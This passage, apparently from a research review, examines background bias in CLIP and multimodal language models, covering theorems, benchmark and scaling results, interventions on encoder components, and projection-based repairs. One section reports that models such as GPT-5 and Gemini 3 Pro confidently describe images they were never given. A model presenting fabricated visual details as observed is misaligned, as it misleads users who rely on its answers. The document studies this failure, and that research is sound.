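CLIP's text embeddings for "waterbird" and "water" are clearly different. If they were the same, CLIP's accuracies on birds and on backgrounds would add up to 100 percent on any mismatched group. In Setlur and colleagues' test, CLIP scored at least 59.4 percent on birds and at least 90.6 percent on backgrounds in every group, a total of at least 150 percent. In measurements by Chuang and colleagues, "waterbird" was only slightly closer to water than to land.

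The 59.4 percent is also above chance, while the theorem predicts that the worst group will fall below chance. It does in other tests. In *SAGE*, the worst-group accuracy of three OpenAI CLIP models ranges from 23.5 to 48.4 percent, depending on the model and the prompt. But a low worst-group score can also come from answer bias, which the theory leaves out by treating the two classes symmetrically. Averaging accuracy over the two minority groups removes much of this bias. Ranasinghe and colleagues' results give an average of 80 percent for OpenAI's CLIP and 43 percent for their CLIP trained on 12 million images. The public-data model averages 52 percent on Balasubramanian and colleagues' rebuilt Waterbirds. So the theorem predicts the direction of the bias correctly but overstates its size for most of these models.

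#### Two dimensions and linear encoders

CLIP's embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and its encoders are not linear. It is easy to see what happens if one drops both restrictions and keeps everything else. The loss is then smallest when every score equals

φ(x)·ω(t) = P(x, t) / [P(x) P(t)] = 2 P(caption t is true | x)

The background classifier becomes perfect. The label classifier chooses the more probable bird given both the object and the background, using Bayes' rule and the association in the training data. For a waterbird on land, it is correct when

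x_r > (σ² / 2) × ln[p / (1 − p)]

With p = 0.95, this gives the following accuracies on the mismatched groups:

| Noise in the object feature (σ) | Accuracy on mismatched groups |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% |
| 0.75 | 59% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 2 | 1% |

A noise level of 0.75 gives 59 percent accuracy on mismatched images and 99 percent on matched ones, which is close to CLIP's performance on Waterbirds. This similarity is weak evidence about CLIP, because nobody has measured p or σ for its training data. But the result does show that background bias can arise even if the text encoder doesn't confuse birds with backgrounds. A model that learned its training data perfectly would still use the background, because the background helps predict the bird in that data.

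#### Captions that name one thing

Real captions often mention both object and scene, as in "a gull in a car park", which might teach the model to keep them apart. Wang and colleagues tested this with ColoredCOCO, which has nine object classes on coloured backgrounds. In each class, 80 percent of the training images shared one background colour. They fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP on captions that named only the object, and then on captions that also named the background colour. When they changed the colours, neither version was noticeably more robust than an ordinary classifier trained on the same images. Replacing the text encoder with a perfect one also made little difference. They fine-tuned on a small artificial dataset, so richer captions might still help in pretraining on hundreds of millions of images.

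### Two other theoretical accounts

Wang and colleagues also have a theorem, and it makes a different assumption about captions. The image and the caption both come from the same two hidden features, one for the object and one for the background, so every caption carries some information about the scene. The encoders are again linear. Write μ for the strength of the background feature and σ for the noise in the object feature, whose strength is 1. If the background nearly always agrees with the label, and

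μ ≥ (σ² + 2) / 2

then the error on mismatched images is at least about one half. For example, with σ = 1, μ = 2 and a background noise of 0.5, the formula gives an error of at least 66 percent on mismatched images and an accuracy of at least 98 percent on matched ones.

The bias comes from a different property of the background in each theorem. In Setlur and colleagues' theorem, the background is the more reliable feature, while in Wang and colleagues' it is mainly the stronger one, for instance because it fills more of the picture. Both are plausible for a photograph of a small bird on a lake. The theorems reach the same conclusion with captions that name one thing and captions that reflect both object and background, so it doesn't seem to depend on which kind is used. Both theorems assume a strong association between object and scene in the training data.

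*SAGE* has a theorem as well, but it explains much less. It defines a "multimodal spurious bias" using the embedding v of an image, the embedding u of a class description and an unmentioned scene feature u_s. A model has the bias if

P(u | v) ≈ P(u | v, u_s) and P(v | u) ≈ P(v | u, u_s)

The two conditions only require that knowing the scene feature adds nothing, which is also true of a model that ignores the scene. They therefore don't imply the paper's claim that the scene feature is almost certain given either the image or the description.

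The theorem then takes an image of class 2 whose scene is tied to class 1 and concludes that the model will favour class 1. The proof requires the probability of class 2 to be near zero for this image, but it derives this by assuming that the bias exists, which is nearly the conclusion. The proof also treats the class description and the scene feature as independent of the image, which would make the probability of class 1 the same for every image. The theorem is better read as a description of the failure than as an account of how training causes it. It doesn't start from a dataset or a training loss, so it can't show whether more data or larger models would help.

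### What the theory implies about scale

In the version without the limits on the encoders, accuracy on mismatched images depends on the noise in the object feature and on how often the object and scene appear together. A larger model might recognise objects better, which is equivalent to less noise. Reducing the noise, σ, from 0.75 to 0.5 raises accuracy from 59 to 90 percent.

More data from the same source leaves p unchanged, so it should help only until the model has learned to recognise the objects. Filtering the data could help if it lowers p. With σ at 0.75, lowering p from 0.95 to 0.80 raises accuracy from 59 to 79 percent. But most filters select images that match their captions well, and there is no obvious reason why that would favour gulls in car parks.

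Setlur and colleagues tested the effect of scale using three sizes of CLIP on Waterbirds and Pythia language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on the two text tasks. As the models grew, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy shrank when they predicted the spurious attribute but stayed the same or widened when they predicted the label. *SAGE* reports a similar result for CLIP on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy, averaged over 80 prompts, was 48.4 percent for the ResNet-50 version, 23.5 percent for ViT-B/32 and 33.3 percent for the much larger ViT-L/14.

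However, Setlur and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on CLIP's image embeddings, using labelled examples and a method that protects accuracy on the worst-performing group. Those classifiers did improve with scale. The larger image encoders therefore seem to represent the birds better, as the theory would suggest, but the zero-shot comparison with class descriptions doesn't make good use of the better representation.

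### A survey of 194 contrastive models

Sarridis and colleagues ran the largest test of scale, using 194 models from OpenCLIP, a public collection of contrastive models. The models had 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and were trained on datasets of 13 million to 12.8 billion images. They measured each model's accuracy on ImageNet and its worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset of images in which a car and a second object are pasted onto a background. The car is a city type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup. The background and the second object can each be urban or rural, whatever the type of car, which makes eight groups. The paper's supplement lists 4,000 training images for each type of car, so the two types are equally common, unlike the birds in Waterbirds. The zero-shot models are not trained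 on these images.

The survey reports Spearman rank correlations, where 1 means two rankings of the models agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of image patches | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

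Model size predicts ImageNet accuracy well but hardly predicts UrbanCars scores, which are somewhat related to training set size. ImageNet accuracy correlates with the UrbanCars score at only 0.27. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83 and 85 percent scored 86.4, 73.6 and 31.2 percent on their worst UrbanCars groups, so ImageNet accuracy is a poor way to choose a model for a task like UrbanCars.

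With 80 prompt templates instead of one, the correlation between model size and the UrbanCars score rises from 0.05 to 0.19, and the correlation for training-set size rises to 0.49. The correlation with model size is weak either way, but it may not be zero.

#### Comparing models that differ only in size

Large models often have better training data too, so a correlation can't isolate the effect of size. Sarridis and colleagues therefore compared models within 11 sets that each shared a model family, training data, image resolution and patch size. Across 26 comparisons of a smaller model with a larger one, the larger model was on average 2.6 points better on ImageNet, 0.6 points worse on CelebA and 4.2 points worse on UrbanCars.

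The paper's introduction and conclusion use the UrbanCars figure as evidence that scaling reduces robustness, but it is too noisy for that. Here are the worst-group accuracies for three of the sets, from the smallest model to the largest:

| Models | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION-2B data | 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0%, 78.4% |
| CLIPA, DataComp-1B data, lower resolution | 52.8%, 79.2%, 58.4% |
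| SigLIP2, WebLI data, lowest resolution | 82.4%, 34.4%, 50.4% |

The larger model won 12 of the 26 comparisons and lost 13. The differences have a standard deviation of about 24 points, so even if all 26 were independent, the average of −4.2 would have a standard error of nearly 5. They are not independent, because one unusual model appears in several comparisons. The sign and size of the average also depend heavily on which pairs one counts. Leaving out the SigLIP and SigLIP2 models changes it to +1.5, while comparing only the smallest and largest model in each set changes it to −10.8.

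These jumps are too large to come from the limited number of test images. Most scores are multiples of 0.8 points, which would fit groups of 125 images and a standard error of about 4 points. Answer bias is a more likely cause. If one model favours "pickup" and another "sedan", their worst-group scores can differ greatly even if the background affects both equally. Publishing the accuracies for all eight groups would show how much of the variation comes from answer bias.

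#### The background is not the main problem on UrbanCars

The survey does group the UrbanCars images by which cues conflict with the car, and gives the rank correlation between scale and accuracy for each kind:

| Images | Model size | Training-set size |
|---|---|---|
| Background and second object both fit the car | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Only the background conflicts | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Only the second object conflicts | 0.25 | 0.50 |
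| Both conflict | 0.16 | 0.54 |

When only the background conflicts, larger models do better almost as reliably as they do on ordinary combinations. The correlation between model size and accuracy falls sharply only when the second object conflicts, for example when a cow stands next to a sedan. Sarridis and colleagues conclude that scaling helps models exploit context, which becomes unreliable when several cues mislead. But their figures suggest that size still helps with background bias, at least when nothing else in the picture is misleading.

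#### Does better data help?

The survey's other main finding is that curated training data can improve the UrbanCars score by up to 25 points over uncurated data of similar size. These are the average scores for models trained on some of the datasets:

| Training data | Type | ImageNet | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFNDR-2B | Filtered and "reinforced" | 78.4% | 78.7% |
| DFN-2B | Filtered | 79.9% | 62.8% |
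| LAION-2B | Loosely filtered | 71.8% | 62.2% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | Described as unfiltered | 75.0% | 54.1% |
| MetaCLIP2-2.5B | Curated | 77.4% | 49.7% |
| DataComp-1B | Filtered | 77.3% | 62.0% |
| CommonPool-1B | Unfiltered | 54.0% | 62.0% |
| CommonPool-12.8B | Unfiltered | 74.7% | 60.8% |

Sarridis and colleagues attribute the 25-point gap between DFNDR-2B and CommonCrawl-2.5B to curation alone, but DFNDR-2B is also "reinforced" with synthetic captions and the outputs of other models as extra training signals. DFN-2B, which is filtered but not reinforced, scores 16 points lower than DFNDR-2B and about the same as the loosely filtered LAION-2B. The models trained on each dataset also have different architectures.

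The "unfiltered" label may also be wrong. The best-known models trained on 2.5 billion CommonCrawl pairs are Meta's MetaCLIP models, and Meta curated that data to balance the concepts in it.

A better comparison is between DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B, because DataComp is a filtered version of CommonPool. The filtered data is associated with much higher ImageNet accuracy, but the UrbanCars averages are identical. MetaCLIP2-2.5B, which is curated, scores below CommonCrawl-2.5B. Curation may well help, but these averages don't show that it generally does.

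The benefit of more data also seems to level off. The CommonPool models average 21.2 percent on UrbanCars with 13 million images, 40.7 percent with 128 million and 62.0 percent with 1 billion, but 60.8 percent with 12.8 billion. Those trained on 13 million images can hardly recognise anything, with an ImageNet accuracy of 3.8 percent, so part of the correlation of 0.41 probably comes from including models that barely work. This pattern of gains that level off is roughly what the theory implies, since more data should help a model recognise objects but not weaken their association with scenes.

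The number of models also makes the survey look more conclusive than it is. Many of the 194 were trained on the same data and have nearly the same architecture, so they amount to far fewer independent observations, and the reported significance levels are too optimistic. The survey is good evidence that a large model with high ImageNet accuracy can still fail badly on UrbanCars, but weaker evidence about which change to a model would prevent this.

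### Why animal photographs gave a different answer

Wang and colleagues found nearly the reverse on CounterAnimal, the set of animals in common and unusual places. Larger models lost less accuracy on the unusual backgrounds, and larger training sets alone made little difference. Filtered data seemed to help. The table shows some of their results, where B, L, H and bigG are increasing sizes of image encoder. The last column is the odds of a correct answer on common backgrounds divided by the odds on unusual ones.

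| Encoder and training data | Common | Unusual | Drop in points | Odds factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 2.4 |
| L, LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 2.4 |
| H, LAION-2B | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 2.2 |
| bigG, LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 2.1 |
| L, LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 | 2.5 |
| L, OpenAI's data | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 | 2.5 |
| L, DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 2.1 |
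| L, DFN-2B | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 | 2.4 |

From the smallest to the largest LAION-2B model, the drop shrinks by almost half, but the odds factor falls only from 2.4 to 2.1. The larger models make fewer mistakes on both kinds of background, and the ratio between the two changes little. The same is true of DFN-2B compared with LAION-2B. Scale and filtering clearly reduce the number of wrong labels on unusual backgrounds, which may be all that a user cares about. It is harder to tell from these numbers whether they make a model rely less on the background.

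That comparison also includes differences between the animals themselves. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), which tested 18 versions of CLIP, concludes that CounterAnimal's drops come mainly from viewpoint, size and confusion between similar species. Masking the background isolates its effect better. Masking removed almost half of the gap for OpenAI's CLIP, but Rubinstein and colleagues report in an appendix that it hardly changed the gap for two models trained on filtered data (about 10 points for a DataComp model and about 6 for a DFN-5B model). If the masks worked as well for these models, the background contributed little to their gaps. This is better evidence for filtered data than anything in the survey, although it comes from only two models, one of which also has a larger image encoder than OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

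*From What to How* (2025) also found that larger versions of CLIP were consistently better at ranking true images of a class above misleading ones that contain only an associated cue. It measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random true image scores higher than a random misleading one. Answer bias, a general tendency to give a class high scores, can distort worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars but doesn't affect AUROC.

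The clash between UrbanCars and the other tests is therefore smaller than it looks. Larger models usually recognise objects better, including objects in front of unusual backgrounds. UrbanCars adds a second, misleading object and measures only the worst of eight groups, so it can easily miss a general improvement. But size and training data don't explain everything. CLIPpy, the modified CLIP that Ranasinghe and colleagues trained on 12 million images, had much smaller gaps on Waterbirds than OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on more than 30 times as much data.

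### What this leaves open for multimodal language models

The theorems apply only to contrastive models. A model such as LLaVA starts from CLIP's image encoder but is then trained further on questions and answers.

Further training could in principle undo some of the bias. In Setlur and colleagues' solution, the image encoder mixes the object and the background in two features:

φ₁ = cos θ × x_r / √(σ² + 1) − sin θ × x_c

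φ₂ = sin θ × x_r / √(σ² + 1) + cos θ × x_c

The paper describes the two as almost fully coupled, but the combination cos θ × φ₁ + sin θ × φ₂ recovers the object feature without the background. A language model trained on top of the encoder could therefore learn to use the object feature. Whether it does depends on the training questions. If nearly every hydrant in the images for those questions stands on a street, relying on the street still works well, for the same reason it did in pretraining on captions.

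Wang and colleagues tested two multimodal language models on CounterAnimal, both with 7 billion parameters. MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell from 48.0 percent on common backgrounds to 39.7 percent on unusual ones, and LLaVA-1.5's fell from 40.1 to 30.1. Comparing these drops of 8 and 10 points with the larger drops of most CLIP models is misleading, because the language models chose from 20 names, while the CLIP results printed next to theirs come from the harder test with 1,000 names. The language models were also wrong more than half the time on common backgrounds, so they had less accuracy to lose.

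Sarridis and colleagues' survey covers only contrastive models, so it doesn't show whether size helps multimodal language models. Hosseini and colleagues' results for Qwen2-VL and the newer Qwen3.5 conflict between COCO and ImageNet, and the two models differ in much more than size. The Qwen-VL and InternVL families both come in several sizes, so one could test every size in a family on the same photographs, with the same question, and compare false alarms with and without the scene cue. Developers may also train different sizes differently, but this test would at least avoid comparing models from different laboratories and years.

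## Where in the model the scene affects the answer

In a multimodal language model, the scene could influence the answer at three points: in the image encoder, in the small network that converts the encoder's vectors into image tokens (the connector), or in the language model. Each possibility predicts something different:

- **Encoder:** It mixes object and scene, so the vectors for a hydrant also depend on the street around it. A classifier that uses only the encoder's output should then have trouble with objects in unusual scenes.
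- **Connector:** It loses details of the object. The object should then be easy to identify from the encoder's vectors but hard to identify from the image tokens.
- **Language model:** It fills in what usually belongs to the scene. It should then report hydrants on streets even when the image tokens clearly show that there are none, and a written description of the street should have a similar effect.

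More than one of these can be true. CLIP has neither a connector nor a language model that generates answers, so its background bias must come from its image encoder or from the embeddings of the class descriptions.

### Classifiers trained on encoder features

Hosseini and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL's image encoder without its language model. They averaged the patch vectors of each HardImageNet photograph. For each of the 15 classes, such as howler monkey, they trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) on these averages to separate that class from the other 14. They excluded from training the 100 photographs with the strongest scene cues and the 100 with the weakest, then compared how often the classifier recognised the object in each set.

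The classifiers did worse on nearly all classes when the cue was weak. Hosseini and colleagues describe the average gap as similar to the full Qwen2-VL's, which was about 6 points. In their most direct comparison, which used the largest training sets, the gap was 8.2 points for the classifiers and 5.8 for Qwen2-VL. The 5.8-point gap has a standard error of only about 1 point. It comes from a single existing ranking of the photographs, so it isn't inflated by picking the largest of many noisy gaps.

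Similar averages don't show that the two gaps have the same cause. If the encoder caused both, classes with large gaps in the classifiers should also have large gaps in Qwen2-VL. The correlation between the two gaps across classes was 0.25, or 0.48 when computed on ranks, and with only 15 classes neither is clearly different from zero. The paper's appendix calls the encoder "largely responsible" in one place and "partially responsible" in another, and the weaker claim is easier to defend.

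The classifiers' own training data could also cause the gap. Most howler monkeys in the training photographs are presumably in trees, while most objects from the other 14 classes are not. A classifier can therefore learn to rely on the trees even if the encoder represents monkey and trees completely separately. Leaving out 200 photographs with extreme cues doesn't remove that association. Averaging the patches makes this worse, because if the monkey covers a tenth of the picture, about nine tenths of the average comes from the background. The full Qwen2-VL doesn't average its patches in this way.

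The gap also shrank as the training sets grew, even though the encoder stayed the same, so at least part of the gap must depend on how the classifiers learned. A fairer test would train the classifiers on photographs in which each class appears equally often with and without its cue. If they still failed in unusual scenes, the encoder would be a more likely cause.

These features may not come from the encoder alone. Each has 3,584 numbers, the size of an image token in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, whereas the encoder's internal vectors have 1,280. Hosseini and colleagues therefore probably took the features after the connector, in which case the test cannot separate the encoder's effect from the connector's.

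### Replacing the components that carry location

Balasubramanian and colleagues provide stronger evidence for the encoder, because they changed its output and measured what happened to the answers. Their method uses the fact that a transformer, the type of network in these encoders, builds its output largely by addition. Each layer has several attention heads, which combine information from different patches, and a small network called an MLP. Each head and each MLP adds a vector to a running total, so one can write the final embedding as a sum:

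z = c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N

Here cᵢ is the direct contribution of one head or MLP in the later layers, and c₀ is the combined contribution of all earlier layers. Several encoders of this type have 65 such heads and MLPs in their last ten layers, counting attention and MLP layers separately.

To find the components that carry location, the researchers embedded the words "sea", "beach", "forest", "desert", "city", "sky" and "marsh" with CLIP's text encoder. They projected each component's contribution, and the whole embedding, onto the space that these seven text embeddings span. A component scored highly if the two projections rose and fell together across ImageNet photographs. The researchers then picked the ten components that were most closely tied to location but not to the class of bird, and replaced each contribution with its average over the Waterbirds images:

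new z = z − Σ (cᵢ − average of cᵢ), summed over the ten components

After this change, the ten components contribute the same vector to every picture, whether the bird is in front of a lake or a bamboo forest. These are the results for a CLIP model trained on public web images:

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Waterbird on land | 50.7% | 74.6% |
| Landbird on water | 53.4% | 74.4% |
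| Landbird on land | 94.8% | 85.7% |

Worst-group accuracy rose from 50.7 to 74.4 percent. Accuracy on the two matched groups fell by 9 to 11 points, as one would expect if the scene had been helping CLIP classify them. The scene's effect on how often CLIP answers "waterbird" fell from 41 points to 9, while the bird's effect rose from 45 to 58.

An intervention like this is better evidence than a correlation. If researchers had only observed that the location components were active on the pictures CLIP misclassified, something else could explain both the activity and the errors, such as birds being harder to see in bamboo. Here only ten contributions changed, while the pictures and the class descriptions stayed the same.

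The paper's tables don't include a control that replaces ten randomly chosen components. But general damage to the embedding is unlikely to explain why accuracy in the two mismatched groups rose from just above 50 percent to about 74, because such damage should push accuracy toward 50 percent in every group.

A scene effect of 9 points remains, so the ten components don't account for all of the scene's influence. Some of the rest may come from other late components or from the early layers in c₀. The method also counts only direct contributions, so it misses any effect that one component has by changing the input to another. Finally, the method applies to CLIP's single embedding of the whole image, while LLaVA uses CLIP's vectors for the separate patches, so the result may not hold for LLaVA.

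### How the background changes the object's own patches

Vilas and colleagues showed two multimodal language models, LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5, each object in its full scene and alone on grey. They traced what happens to the patches that lie entirely within the object. These patches have the same pixels in both versions, so any difference in a patch's vector between the two must come from the surroundings.

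The vectors changed considerably. The average cosine similarity between the two versions across all layers of the language model was 0.57 for LLaVA and 0.68 for InternVL.

How the similarity changes across layers may help locate the source. LLaVA's similarity rises through the layers, so it must be below its average of 0.57 near the start. The object's vectors therefore already depend heavily on the surroundings when they enter the language model. LLaVA's connector can't be responsible because it converts each patch separately, which leaves the encoder. In InternVL, the similarity falls through the layers, which suggests that its language model mixes in more of the surroundings in later layers.

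Photographs rarely have a grey background, so some of the change in this comparison may come from adding the grey rather than from removing the kitchen. Similarities are also hard to compare across layers, because the vectors at some layers may all point in roughly similar directions.

Larger changes are associated with more errors. After adjusting for object size, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity multiplied the odds of naming the object correctly by about 2.1 for LLaVA and 2.5 for InternVL. This doesn't prove that the mixing causes the errors, because a sharp, typical picture of a bed may be both easier to name and less affected by its surroundings.

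Mixing information about the scene into an object's vectors can also be useful. InternVL named objects more accurately with the scene than without it, so an effect of the surroundings on those vectors is not by itself evidence of a fault.

### Does the connector lose the object?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models*, blame "mapping deficiency", by which they mean that a model hasn't learned which visual features go with which category names. They don't mean a fault in the connector, though the term sounds like one.

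They reached this conclusion mainly by ruling out two other causes of failure on medical and molecular images. Longer prompts that explained the categories helped little on average, so they ruled out misunderstanding of the question. They also ruled out poor visual features, because simple classifiers trained on CLIP's features did well. On HAM10000, a set of skin images, such a classifier scored 84.0 percent, compared with 21.9 percent for zero-shot CLIP and 53.0 percent for GPT-4.

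But CLIP has no connector and fails at least as badly as the multimodal models, so the missing association between features and names can't be specific to the connector. The trained classifiers also had labelled examples of the task, which the zero-shot models did not. The classifiers' success shows that the features contain the necessary information, but it doesn't show why zero-shot models fail to use it.

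Zhang and colleagues found that adding eight labelled examples to the prompt raised Gemini's accuracy on the skin images from 53.3 to 75.6 percent. This fits their explanation, though examples could also help by showing how the categories are meant to be used.

Another of their experiments is closer to background bias. They gave GPT-4 and Gemini examples in which the first class always came from one domain and the second class from another, then tested them on images with the opposite pairing. In iWildCam, a collection of wildlife camera images, domains generally correspond to camera sites, so this resembles a misleading background. Gemini's accuracy fell from 92.9 to 78.6 percent with two such examples but was 93.6 percent with eight. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 80 to 86 percent with two examples. A misleading prompt can apparently make a model rely on the wrong feature, but these results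 are too inconsistent to show how often this happens.

None of these experiments compares the object information before and after the connector, so there is little evidence for or against the connector as a source of background bias. One could make this comparison by training the same classifiers on the vectors entering and leaving the connector, using images that balance objects and scenes.

### Removing the object's patches

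To test whether models fill in missing objects, Hosseini and colleagues removed objects from photographs. They deleted the patches containing the object before the encoder processed them, because painting over it would leave a visible silhouette. Qwen2-VL later merges four neighbouring patches into one image token, so they deleted every block of 28 by 28 pixels that the object touched. They also tested completely black images. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers when models were asked whether the object was there. The correct answer is now "no".

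| Object classes and image | Qwen2-VL | Llama-3.2 | LLaVA-v1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardImageNet, object deleted, with cue | 50.2% | 31.5% | 45.7% |
| HardImageNet, object deleted, without cue | 37.2% | 20.4% | 34.6% |
| HardImageNet, black image | 6.6% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
| COCO, object deleted, with cue | 35.3% | 34.8% | 40.0% |
| COCO, object deleted, without cue | 15.1% | 15.1% | 16.4% |
| COCO, black image | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

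All three models reported the missing object more often when the cue was present. Qwen2-VL reported it in 50.2 percent of the HardImageNet photographs with the cue and 37.2 percent of those without it, compared with about 1 percent of ordinary photographs that had neither the object nor the cue. Most of its false alarms with the cue present therefore can't be due to the cue. In the HardImageNet photographs, the cue multiplied the odds of a false alarm by only 1.7.

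One likely reason is that the remaining patches keep their position information, which gives the encoder indirect evidence of the deleted object's shape and size. Shadows, reflections and small parts outside the outline may also remain. "Without cue" only means that one cue is weak, so the rest of the scene can still suggest the object. The models were also probably never trained on pictures with missing patches, which can make their answers unreliable.

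Hosseini and colleagues tested whether Qwen2-VL detects the hole by asking it "Is something wrong with this image?" about a photograph of a howler monkey. When they blacked out the monkey, the model described an animal's silhouette floating in the air. When they deleted the monkey's patches instead, it described branches and leaves and reported nothing wrong. This is reassuring, but it is one photograph, and a hole could affect an answer without appearing in the model's description. Across HardImageNet, Qwen2-VL answered "yes" about as often with black silhouettes as with deleted patches (53.1 percent with the cue and 35.7 without), so the two methods may differ less than this example suggests.

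The black images are a cleaner test because they contain neither a scene nor a hole, so a "yes" must come from the question or from a general tendency to answer "yes". However, 15 classes and three wordings make only 45 different questions. If a model answers each question the same way for every black image, a rate of 6.6 percent means it answered "yes" to about three questions. LLaVA never reported an object in a black image, but it reported the deleted object in 45.7 percent of photographs with the cue. For LLaVA at least, these false alarms depend on what remains in the picture.

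That still doesn't show that the language model is responsible. The encoder processed the remaining patches after the deletion, and it may represent trees much as it represents a monkey in trees. A test could separate these explanations by replacing the image with a written description, such as "a street with parked cars", and asking the language model how likely a photograph of the scene is to include a hydrant. If its answers varied between scenes in the same way as the false alarms on photographs, associations from text would be a plausible cause.

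Vilas and colleagues tested the reverse association, from object to scene, by giving the language models underlying LLaVA and InternVL the name of an object without an image and asking for the scene. LLaVA's language model named a scene in which the object can occur in 79 percent of cases, and InternVL's did so in 94 percent. These language models have therefore learned many of the associations that could produce background bias, but the experiment doesn't show whether they use them when given an image.

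### Answers without any image

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models by asking about images without supplying them, for example by requesting that they read a licence plate. On average, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models described visual details without any sign of uncertainty more than 60 percent of the time. With extra instructions typical of benchmark tests, most models did so 90 to 100 percent of the time.

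Four models also answered questions from six benchmarks with and without the images or videos. Without the images or videos, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on average, but this figure includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 80 percent with images and guesses at random without them would keep 62.5 percent of its accuracy, even though it used nothing from the text.

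Guessing is only part of the explanation, though. Asadi and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays, and it outperformed the large multimodal models and radiologists on new questions from the same benchmark. The questions evidently contain clues to their answers. GPT-5.1 also did worse when the researchers told it there was no image and asked it to guess. They suggest that a model processes questions differently when it assumes an image exists, but the instruction to guess could also make its answers more cautious.

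Models that can answer questions without an image may still use the image when they have one. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* describes a test in which researchers removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without an image. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.0 percent before the removal and 68.2 percent after it. On MicroVQA, which uses microscope images, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5 to 15.4 percent. How much a model depends on the image therefore varies greatly by model and task.

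*Mirage* is only indirect evidence about background bias. The text of a medical question can reveal the answer by naming a disease or giving the patient's history, but "Is there a waterbird in the image?" contains almost no clue. The study shows that a language model can answer a visual question confidently from text, but not that it does so when the image contains a lake and a sparrow.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that ordinary training permits this behaviour. If the question nearly determines the answer, a model that ignores the image has almost as low a training loss as one that uses it. Every training example also includes an image, so the model is never trained on what to do without one. Across the paper's ten domains, the image raises accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points, so the argument is convincing only for some kinds of question.

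A similar argument may apply to scenes. A model that ignored the picture would do badly on hydrants, but one that recognised only the street might do fairly well if, in the training images, most hydrants stand on streets and most streets have hydrants. This is the same incentive as in the theorems about pretraining on captions, and it would affect both the language model and the encoder.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for such behaviour inside models that did have the image. They rephrased each question several times and compared the model's answers with and without the picture. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave nearly the same response without the picture, and normal if the model said it couldn't answer without it. They then trained classifiers to tell the two apart from the model's internal activity. With pairs of rephrasings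 that had different labels, linear classifiers were right 72.2 percent of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 61.2 percent for Qwen3-32B-VL, where chance is 50 percent.

Ben-Levi and colleagues found this signal in the language model but not in the image encoder or the connector. This is weak evidence that the scene affects the answer in the language model, because the design made the result almost inevitable. Both questions in a pair refer to the same image, and the encoders in these models process the image without the question. The encoder's output is therefore identical for both questions, and no classifier could use it to tell them apart. The result would have been the same even if the encoder badly confused objects with scenes.

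## Repairs and what they cost

Researchers have tried to reduce background bias by editing embeddings, choosing prompts, changing the image and retraining. Most of the tests used CLIP on Waterbirds. Without any repair, the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP scores from 27.3 to 45.3 percent in its worst group across the four papers compared here, so each repair should be judged against the baseline in its own paper.

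### Removing a background direction

Suppose that v is a direction in the embedding space that represents the background. Projection removes it from an embedding z:

z′ = z − [(z·v) / (v·v)] v

Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, give an example with two-number embeddings. The first number is positive for water and negative for land, and the second is positive for a landbird and negative for a waterbird. An image of a landbird on a lake has the embedding (0.7, 0.3), the description "waterbird" has (0.4, −0.6) and "landbird" has (−0.4, 0.6). The dot products are 0.10 for waterbird and −0.10 for landbird, so the model wrongly classifies the image as a waterbird. Removing the pure water direction, v = (1, 0), changes the image embedding to (0, 0.3). The scores become −0.18 for waterbird and 0.18 for landbird, so the model now classifies the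 image correctly.

In practice, v is an estimate. With v = (0.9, 0.1), which includes a little of the landbird direction, "landbird" still scores higher, 0.14 to −0.14. But projecting out v = (0.5, 0.5) leaves (0.2, −0.2), and the answer is wrong again because the projection removed the evidence for the bird along with the water.

Chuang and colleagues applied projection to the class descriptions instead of the images. They described the backgrounds in prompts, put the embeddings of these prompts into the columns of a matrix A, and removed all the directions at once with

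P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

Because P₀ is symmetric, z·(P₀t) = (P₀z)·t. Apart from rescaling, it therefore makes no difference whether one projects the images or the descriptions, and the result depends on which directions one removes. A few prompts may describe the background poorly, so Chuang and colleagues added a calibration step. It uses pairs of descriptions with the same bird and different backgrounds, which should have nearly the same embedding after the edit. The calibrated matrix P minimises

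‖P − P₀‖² + (λ/|S|) Σ ‖Pzᵢ − Pzⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over the set S of pairs and λ sets how much they count. The solution has an exact formula and requires no images.

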